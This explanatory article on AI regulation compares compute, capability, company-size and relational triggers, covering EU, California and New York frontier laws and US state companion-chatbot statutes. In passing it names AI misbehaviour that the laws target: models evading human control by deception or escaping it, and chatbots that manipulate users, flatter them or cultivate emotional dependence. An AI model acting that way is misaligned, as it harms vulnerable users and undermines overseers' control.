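# Regulating AI systems by the relationships they form rather than their capabilities

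## What is a regulatory trigger, and what have AI laws used as one?

Few laws on artificial intelligence apply to every AI system. A legislature worried about the most powerful models, or about chatbots that teenagers confide in, has to specify some fact that separates those systems from spam filters and satellite navigation. That fact is the law's trigger, and the law's duties apply only when it is true of a system, a company or a use.

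Laws on the most powerful models have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training them as their trigger. Since 2025, a dozen US states and China have adopted rules for systems that hold repeated conversations with the same person, store what that person told them and simulate a friend or partner. These rules have a relational trigger, meaning that whether they apply depends mostly on the relationship between system and user. The choice of trigger determines who has to comply, and an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT can fall under both kinds of rules or neither.

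### Who is covered, and what they must do

A regulatory trigger is the condition that determines who has to comply with a law's duties. In SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, the trigger was originally a model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). An amendment added that the training must have cost at least $100 million. The bill's main duties were to submit a safety plan and to take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage.

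A law's trigger can be debated separately from the duties it imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticize the trigger without assessing the merits of the duties. They would rather cover companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development ($1 billion a year in their sample text), and they note that such a trigger could be paired with either light or strict duties.

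Many triggers are numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. Its examples come from outside AI. American businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, and banks with $250 billion in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve. Relational triggers are mostly descriptions of behaviour or design, which leaves more room for dispute about who they cover.

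### Why the trigger is usually a stand-in

Legislatures want to prevent harm, so a preventive duty has to start before the harm happens. The law therefore relies on a proxy, something observable now that tends to go with the harm later. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute as a proxy but not to proxies in general, and write that the law uses them "all the time".

The legal drinking age is a familiar example. It is aimed at people who cannot drink responsibly, but bartenders can't identify them by sight, so American law uses age instead. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers some twenty-year-olds who would drink responsibly, and under-inclusive because it misses some people over 21 who would not. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used the drinking age as an example of under-inclusion, but according to DeCew's review of his work, he did not think either kind of error made a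 rule defective. When people find a counterexample, they must decide whether to keep the rule or revise it. They often keep it, and it then applies even where it gives the wrong result.

Regulators use computing power, revenue or spending as triggers more often than performance. Although *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) itself defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, it attributes regulators' preference partly to these cruder measures being easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

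Training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions with several such layers easily stop serving their purpose. Its example is the American export control on supercomputers in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines soon passed the threshold, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the measure eventually became obsolete, so for several years the controls did little or nothing. A definition based directly on risk would avoid this problem in theory, but risk is harder to measure than capability, and capability is much harder to measure than compute.

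Relational triggers also rely on a chain of proxies. Memory and personal questions are proxies for attachment, and attachment is a proxy for dependence, or for the despair or delusion that a chatbot may contribute to. Each link is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence, and showing that compute thresholds are flawed doesn't provide any.

### The kinds of trigger in use

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact. Ball and Ramakrishnan sort triggers into those based on models, uses and companies. Both works date from mid-2025, and neither scheme lists the relationship between a system and its user, which the table adds.

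| Trigger | Example | When the fact is knowable |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act: more than 10^25 FLOP | Before training, by estimate |
| Tested capability | US Executive Order 14110 (since revoked): high performance at tasks such as helping non-experts make weapons | After training |
| Company size | New York's RAISE Act: a revenue threshold of $500 million | At any time, from the accounts |
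| Purpose of use | Texas HB 1709 (a 2025 bill): AI that affects decisions on jobs, banking or insurance | When someone puts the system to that use |
| Harmful output | Incident reporting, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposes it: events that harm life, property or finances | After the harm |
| Relationship with the user | New York's 2025 companion law: a system that retains user information across sessions and starts emotional conversations | Partly from the design, partly only in use |

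Laws most often define frontier models by compute, according to the think tank Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, which compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. In the EU, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". A model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists three compute-based regimes and marks only the European one as in force, but it omits the frontier laws of California and New York, which also use compute thresholds.

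Tested capability has been used as a trigger mainly outside legislation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted safety frameworks that require stronger security and deployment controls for models with certain capabilities, while regulators have used training compute as a proxy for capability.

Laws can also combine triggers, using "or" to widen coverage or "and" to narrow it. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models above 10^26 FLOP *or* models of similar performance, so that it would not miss capable models trained cheaply. The final version covered models above the compute threshold *and* the cost threshold, to avoid covering too many models. A company-size threshold can also narrow coverage. In March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI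 Laws 2026* (2026), New York amended the RAISE Act, its law on frontier developers, and narrowed the definition of a "large frontier developer" to a $500 million revenue threshold.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a developer can hardly follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that the rules apply to it. A relational trigger can create the same problem. An operator (the company that offers the service, as opposed to the developer that trained the model) knows at launch whether its product stores memories, but not which users will come to depend on it. The report also warns about verification. Under an earlier New York rule on AI, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many showed no compliance.

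### Companions, assistants and agents

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a conversational AI system that offers or simulates a continuing social or emotional relationship. According to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), these chatbots usually express affection, have a stable personality and remember personal details, and some also have avatars, allow romantic interaction or send unprompted messages. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are conversational products sold for many purposes, from drafting letters to fixing code.

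Companion apps and general assistants both run on large language models. Companion companies create their personas by retraining such a model and giving it standing instructions. The same base model could power both a homework helper and a simulated girlfriend, so a trigger based on training compute would not distinguish them. Users also don't always keep to a product's intended purpose. Fraser and colleagues report that people increasingly use general assistants for companionship, and that attachment often grows slowly in someone who began with practical tasks.

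Many definitions rely on memory across sessions, where a session is one conversation. A language model on its own carries nothing over between conversations, so the operator adds memory by storing notes or old transcripts and feeding the relevant parts back to the model when the user returns. Someone who mentioned a divorce in March may then get a question about it in May. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* summarizes the New York and California definitions as covering systems that simulate a continuous human-like relationship by asking for past details and remembering them. But memory alone would be a badly over-inclusive trigger, because general assistants have it too, and they may use it only to save a user from having to repeat a nut allergy.

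Long-running agents are the hardest products to classify. These AI systems keep memory of one user and act for that person over months or years, for example by answering mail or paying bills. They need no persona or affection. Ansari observes that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once it has tools and persistent memory. Persistent memory, which companion laws treat as a sign of a relationship, is therefore also a source of capability that training compute does not measure.

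### How relational triggers arrived

Fraser and colleagues write that, within six months, companion chatbots went from a "low-risk" application with only basic transparency duties under the EU AI Act to one of the few uses of AI to draw rapid regulation in several places. Australia, California and New York acted between August and November 2025, after several deaths drew public attention. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, making it the first state to regulate such systems, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026.

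Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had also enacted chatbot laws by the spring of 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted eleven states with such laws by June, and Hawaii became the twelfth in July. The Future of Privacy Forum counted nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states that year in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). China also adopted national rules in 2026, with emotional interaction as the trigger.

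*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the latest count, still lists twelve laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were then in effect. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

Only seven of the twelve states have relational triggers in the strict sense. Tobey and colleagues note that the other five (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) use broader wording, which covers any bot that simulates human conversation. Their trigger is closer to conversation than to a relationship. Counts of chatbot laws in general also differ. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists 2025 chatbot laws in New Hampshire, Utah and Maine, none of which is among the twelve.

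In the autumn of 2026, two states that already had such laws added new duties. California's new law, signed on 10 September, sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. New York's, signed on 28 October, bans a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that interact with children. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, these include suggesting that the chatbot has an actual relationship with the child. New York therefore uses a simulated relationship to help determine which products the law covers, and also forbids chatbots from simulating one with a child.

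### Different laws for different harms

Compute thresholds and companion laws address different risks. The drafters of compute thresholds were concerned with catastrophe. Executive Order 14110 listed the tasks of concern: making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to build, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. Companion laws respond to psychological harm and manipulation, and the risks that Fraser and colleagues describe include dependency, the reinforcement of harmful thoughts and the gradual displacement of human relationships. It would therefore be unfair to fault a compute threshold for missing a small companion app, or a companion law for not covering a model that could help design a pathogen.

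*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends, as a default, choosing the threshold that matches the purpose of the law. Following that advice would resolve part of the dispute, because a legislature worried about both kinds of harm can use both kinds of trigger. It would leave open how well each proxy tracks the harm it was meant for, and how to regulate systems that raise both worries. For example, a lonely user might confide every night in a general assistant trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In Europe, the developer has systemic-risk duties because of the size of the training run. If European law treats the nightly conversations as it treats companion chatbots, they add little more than a duty to disclose that the user is talking to a machine.

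## What do compute and capability thresholds catch and miss?

The EU, California and New York all start with the number of operations used to train a model, but the EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no change to that number, although the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, had by then revised other parts of the act.

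California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results). Any company that trains a model above the threshold, whatever its revenue, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments.

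New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces both states' frameworks to SB 53.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other route or condition | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | The Commission can designate models below it | The Commission amends it by delegated act |
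| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million brings further duties | A state department recommends changes yearly; the legislature decides |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | The legislature amends the act |

### What the count measures

Developers can estimate training compute before they train anything, with a rule of thumb:

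C ≈ 6ND

C is the total number of operations in the training run, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which gives 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C is about 6ND. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those parameters.

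Take a companion app that runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 1/14 of the European threshold and 1/139 of California's. A model trained on the same data would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the European threshold and about 1.1 trillion to reach California's.

Suppose the operator now fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of affectionate dialogue to turn it from a general text model into a simulated girlfriend. This adds 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 15,000, so the total remains roughly 7.2 × 10^23. The conversations that follow add nothing, because both laws count training and leave out the computation a model uses to answer people. The total would be the same whether the app had a hundred users or ten million, and whether they were mildly amused by it or unable to sleep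 without it.

European law does apply to this model, but less strictly. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is "general-purpose", which brings documentation and copyright duties for its developer. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original compute. The companion operator in the example uses far less than that.

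A legislature could lower the systemic-risk threshold until it covered the app. The lower threshold would also cover translation and coding models of the same size, and it would still miss the same app if it ran on a slightly smaller model.

### Why legislatures chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the fullest defence of the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute rises with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can check it. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves universities and most startups alone. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy, so they wanted it used only as a first filter. In their proposal, exceeding the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results determine what safeguards a model needs.

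The European rule is close to this, since a developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold if they have equivalent capabilities *or impact*, and the criteria, listed in an annex to the act, include the number of registered end-users. A small model with a very large number of users could therefore qualify in principle. But the designation would apply to the model and its systemic risks, so a companion app with a modest number of very dependent users would probably not be considered.

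Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, how complex that determination is, and whether people outside the company can verify it. These criteria are a rough checklist for a good trigger. Compute does well on the first two. Among relational triggers, memory across sessions would also do fairly well. Emotional reliance would do badly on the first, because an operator can't know about it at launch.

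Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify than Heim and Koessler hoped. In a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov had estimated that one line of Anthropic's Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain. After Anthropic published information on its training in December 2026, he considered a figure about four times lower. Estimating is difficult partly because chips can work at different levels of numerical precision, and low-precision operations cost much less. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for precision. An inspector with access to the company's records could settle the number, but outsiders working from prices and chip counts can easily be wrong by enough to matter.

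### The same capability for less compute

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds as then designed would probably fail to reduce risk. She saw the relationship between compute and risk as uncertain and fast-changing. Smaller models regularly outperformed much larger ones released a year or two earlier, and techniques applied after training could improve a model without adding much to its compute total.

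There are now better estimates of how quickly the relationship changes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then modelled capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b reflects the quality of the training methods. To separate the two, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family the methods stay the same and only the size changes, so the slope gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a factor of about six. In other words, the compute needed for a given level of capability fell about sixfold each year.

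At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take under 10^25 about fifteen months later. After two years and nine months, it would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as the companion model above. But this calculation relies on an uncertain average. The three LLaMA families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range was from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test this. If the gains are concentrated in very large runs, small models will lag further behind than the calculation implies.

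They left out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. These models are awkward for a regulator because a small model can gain abilities that someone else used compute to develop, and SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not expressly address the larger model's training run.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released data on the company's training progress. According to Radar Digital's account of his post, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong thread where Nesov was commenting.

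This matters for SB 53 because its definition of a "frontier model" applies to each model separately. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a "frontier model" in California, however well it performs, and releasing it doesn't require a transparency report. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained at least one model above the threshold. Nesov thinks its largest models probably are above it, which is consistent with the word "most". Still, a law written for the most capable models now appears to miss some of them. This can happen even if no developer deliberately avoids the threshold.

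How much this weakens compute thresholds depends on how capable a model must be before it is dangerous. backslashN reads the disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov is less sure. He guesses that one of Anthropic's most capable models took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods have cut the requirement by a factor of about three, so matching it would still take 10^26 operations, which requires a lot of hardware. His figures are guesses, but they show how a fixed threshold can go out of date while the most dangerous capabilities still require a lot of compute.

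Europe's lower threshold has the opposite problem. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the number reflects the technology of 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Raising the threshold would exempt unremarkable models, but it would also exempt efficient models that deserve attention, as California's threshold already does. A single threshold can't fix both errors, because developers are using more compute for ordinary models while good models need less.

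### Testing for capability instead

The alternative is to test what a model can do, as developers' own safety frameworks already require. A typical framework describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the level at which it requires further safeguards. The developer tests each major model, and the safeguards apply if the model reaches that level or the developer can't rule out that it has.

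SB 53 gives these frameworks legal force indirectly. Large frontier developers must define their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, publish how they assess them, and follow what they publish. Compute and revenue determine which companies have to test, and the companies decide what counts as a dangerous result. California may take that decision away from them. The November recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment.

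Tests measure something closer to the harm than compute does, but they come only after training, and a poor test can underestimate the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing limits that laboratories would adopt themselves on an earlier measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. According to Radar Digital's report on Kaplan's post, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. A measure fixed before the last stage of training will miss what that stage adds.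 This is a serious gap for companion products, because their warmth and personality come largely from the later stages.

Persuasion is the closest the frameworks have come to tracking emotional harm, and developers have disagreed about how to handle it. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, but dropped it in the April 2025 version and left the problem to usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in its 2024 policy but considered the ability too poorly understood for a commitment. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "harmful manipulation" threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings at severe scale. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models also lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories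 must assess.

Those versions of the three companies' frameworks had no threshold for emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests for new models. A company may retrain or delay a model that fails a baseline test, but for a tracked capability it publishes a level and commits to safeguards in advance.

Persuasion tests are also a poor measure of reliance. They measure whether a model can move people towards a target belief or action, but a person can come to depend on a chatbot that never tries to change their mind, and may do so precisely because it agrees with them. Reliance is hard to treat as a model capability because it depends on the user, on how often they talk, and on product features such as memory and unprompted messages, which an operator can add without changing the model.

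SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude most harms from AI companions even if a developer tracked them. It covers only death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. If a chatbot contributed to sixty suicides over two years, those would be sixty separate incidents, and encouraging a user's despair isn't among the listed kinds of conduct. The capability tests that SB 53 requires would therefore not need to cover it.

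### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. This has a practical advantage after the Anthropic disclosure, because it would cover a large developer whatever the size of any one training run, so its efficiently trained models would still fall under the law. They also argue that much of the risk lies in what a company does as a whole, including how it secures its models and uses them internally before release. A rule triggered by a particular model's training run is an awkward way to regulate those activities. Financial regulation offers a precedent, since supervisors oversee a large bank as an institution rather than loan by loan.

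The revenue test in SB 53 uses part of this idea, but a company's revenue matters only if it trains a model above 10^26 operations. A pure spending trigger would drop that condition. It would also miss a small company with a dangerous model, and falling compute requirements make such a company more likely. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature recognized that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The November recommendations go further by proposing baseline standards for all AI companies, regardless of size. Those standards would remove the main attraction of the existing thresholds for industry, which is that few companies have to comply. Ziosi identifies which companies the law should cover as one of the choices still open in implementing SB 53.

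A spending threshold is a rather arbitrary way to choose which companies to regulate for the relationships their AI systems form with users. A threshold of $1 billion a year would cover the largest makers of general assistants, which a great many people use for comfort. But unless the duties changed, those companies would have to publish a plan for managing bioweapon and cyberattack risks. A startup that rents an 8-billion-parameter model and sells it as a devoted partner would spend a tiny fraction of the threshold and be exempt, though its users might be far more attached.

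## How does a law define a relationship with an AI system?

Legislatures have mostly listed things that a system can do, does, or is meant to do, rather than decide in the abstract what counts as a relationship. Almost any wording of a companion law would cover a chatbot sold as a devoted partner, but the wording matters more for products that people buy for other reasons. For example, a language tutor might remember which verbs a learner got wrong last week, greet her by name, and ask on Monday how Friday's exam went. The tutor's legal position depends on whether the law lists what a system can do, what it does, or what it is meant to do.

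The Future of Privacy Forum sorts these definitions into three models. A social-capability definition, like the one in California's SB 243, covers a system that can sustain a relationship, whether or not it does. (The forum calls this "capability-based", which is easy to confuse with tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.) A behaviour-based definition, like New York's, covers a system that shows certain relational behaviours in use. An intent-based definition covers a system that its maker designed or marketed for companionship. The forum's example is the GUARD Act, a federal bill. The models are useful as a first way to sort definitions, but most laws and bills mix them.

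### California and Washington: what a system is able to do

Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the official text of SB 243, a companion chatbot must be an AI system that has a natural-language interface and gives "adaptive, human-like responses", as nearly every chatbot built on a large language model does. It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which under the statute includes exhibiting anthropomorphic features (ones that make it seem human) and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

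The word "including" makes the sentence ambiguous. It may mean that a companion chatbot needs both of those things, or that they are only examples of how a chatbot can meet social needs. Under the second reading, SB 243 doesn't require the ability to sustain a relationship, and a chatbot that comforts a lonely person once and then forgets the conversation could qualify.

Washington's HB 2225 has a clearer structure. In the wording quoted in Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), the definition omits social needs, treats anthropomorphic features as part of the human-like responses, and makes the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" a separate requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) places both states in the capability model and suggests that "social needs" may make California's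 law the broader of the two. California's law is broader if "including" introduces examples, but narrower if a system must meet everything listed, because social needs would then be an additional condition.

Neither definition mentions memory, although a chatbot that forgot its users between conversations would have trouble meeting Washington's definition. Neither mentions marketing or purpose, so the forum expects that tutoring systems and coaching assistants could fall under these laws even when companionship isn't their main function.

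California's definition of a companion chatbot doesn't require that a reasonable person could believe the chatbot is human, though some summaries, including Morrison Foerster's, add that test. The statute uses the test only to determine when an operator must display a notice that the chatbot is artificial. A chatbot that constantly reminds people it is software can still be a companion chatbot, in which case its operator needs a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. This makes sense because people can become attached to a chatbot they know is software.

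Both states also use relationships in their exclusions, but these conditions depend on what a system does, while the main definitions depend on what it is able to do. California exempts a stand-alone voice-activated speaker if it "does not sustain a relationship" across interactions or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. Washington puts a similar condition on its exemption for business chatbots, so a customer service bot there could lose its exemption if it started acting as a customer's friend.

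### New York and Oregon: what a system does

New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". It then lists how the system does so:

- It retains information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, in order to personalize the interaction and keep the user engaged.
- It asks unprompted, emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to the user.
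- It sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) joins its three criteria with "and", so a system must meet all of them. This leaves a large gap. A chatbot could remember every detail of a user's divorce and discuss it with him every night for a year, but it would not be an "AI companion" under the New York definition if it never raised the subject of his feelings unprompted.

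The words "designed to simulate" also add an element of intent to the definition, even though it is labelled "behaviour-based". An operator might argue that it added memory for convenience, not to simulate a relationship. But the statute links the design to the three behaviours with the word "by", so if a system did all three, a court would probably treat that as good evidence that its makers designed it to simulate a relationship.

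Under New York's law, human relationships include, but are not limited to, "intimate, romantic or platonic interactions or companionship." The law therefore covers more than simulated romantic partners, and one could argue that a simulated teacher also qualifies.

Oregon's definition was initially closer to California's. The bill as introduced, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions*, covered software that could perform "one or more" of several actions, including mimicking social interaction that could meet "some users' social needs". The final version, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), replaced that list with New York's three behaviours and joined them with "and". A system now has to show all three behaviours, whereas one capability would have been enough under the original bill.

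Oregon's wording on unprompted questions is slightly looser than New York's, since the questions need only "suggest or concern emotional topics". However, Oregon's exclusions are wider and include software that operates solely for education. The Future of Privacy Forum considers Oregon's law the most targeted of the three West Coast laws.

### The GUARD Act: from purpose to behaviour

The GUARD Act would require operators to verify the age of everyone who uses an AI companion and to bar minors from using one. Its definition of "AI companion" would therefore determine whether a fifteen-year-old could use a product at all. That definition has changed a great deal since Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill in October 2025.

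The original text of the GUARD Act, reproduced in AGORA's *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025), is the version that fits the intent-based model. It covered chatbots with adaptive, human-like responses "designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication, or "interpersonal or emotional interaction".

Hawley's substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), drops the word "designed". It covers a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" in one of these ways:

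- It shows persistent affection or attachment towards the user.
- It engages in interactions that involve emotional disclosures from the user.
- It presents a persistent identity or character and holds itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

The bill is now behaviour-based, but unlike New York's law, it requires only one of these behaviours. If "sustained" describes only the relationship and not the "emotional interaction", a chatbot could qualify in a single conversation by responding sympathetically when a user confesses something painful. Whether it qualifies would then depend partly on what the user chose to disclose.

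EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, agrees that the new definition is narrower than the old one, which could have covered search tools. It still worries that the new definition could cover customer service bots that recognize frustration and respond with empathy. The bill seems unlikely to cover simple bots, because it excludes chatbots that give only contextualized replies and can't respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. That exclusion would not apply to a customer service bot that can discuss anything.

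The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to a statement from Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The full Senate could then consider it, as Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. It competes with other legislation. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, another Senate committee later advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, which conflict with a package the House has already passed.

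### Five companion laws without a relationship in their basic scope

Tobey and colleagues count the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska among the twelve companion laws, although the basic scope of these five includes any bot that simulates human conversation.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, defines the regulated service as an AI system that is accessible to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive communications. The definition doesn't mention memory, repeated contact, a persona or emotion, so a general chatbot that answers one question about a train timetable and retains nothing about the user meets it as fully as Replika does.

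The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) in effect uses conversation as the trigger for its duties, some of which concern relationships. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures to prevent statements that simulate emotional dependence. The April version of the bill also required the operator to let minors control whether the service retained information from earlier sessions to personalize later ones. This approach has the advantage that nobody has to prove a relationship before the duties apply.

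Colorado's exclusions also contain a relational test. The April bill exempted a "narrowly tailored" educational tool for use in a school setting if its makers had not designed it "to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) removed "narrowly tailored", which made the exemption depend more on the companionship test. The same amendment used that test in a new exclusion for chatbots inside other services.

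### Words that the statutes leave open

SB 243 doesn't define "sustain", "relationship" or "social needs". "Multiple interactions" could mean as few as two. "A user's social needs" could refer to the needs of a typical user or of the loneliest one, and almost any system that talks might meet some social need of a user who has nobody else to talk to. The New York and Oregon laws don't use the term "social needs", but they don't specify when a question becomes emotional or how long a dialogue must last to be "ongoing".

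The word "continuing" in SB 243 affects a duty rather than the law's scope. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours during a "continuing" interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the clock restarts if the user leaves for a few minutes to use the bathroom. People injured by a violation can sue, so California courts may eventually have to answer such questions, but none appears to have done so yet.

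The closest thing to an official interpretation comes from rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed on 11 August 2026. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), defines a "continuous" interaction as a sequence of exchanges that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity". The interaction can extend across several conversation threads or chatbot profiles. The draft doesn't specify how long a temporary pause can last, so it is unclear whether a night's sleep ends the interaction.

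The draft also explains how the department would apply the companionship test in Colorado's exclusions. It would consider all the circumstances, including these:

- whether the service has anthropomorphic features, such as personalized dialogue or the option to give the chatbot a name, gender, avatar or backstory;
- whether its training and deployment promoted, or failed to address, sycophancy or outputs that simulate empathy and offer continual validation;
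- whether it can recall and respond to a user's characteristics, preferences and past conversations.

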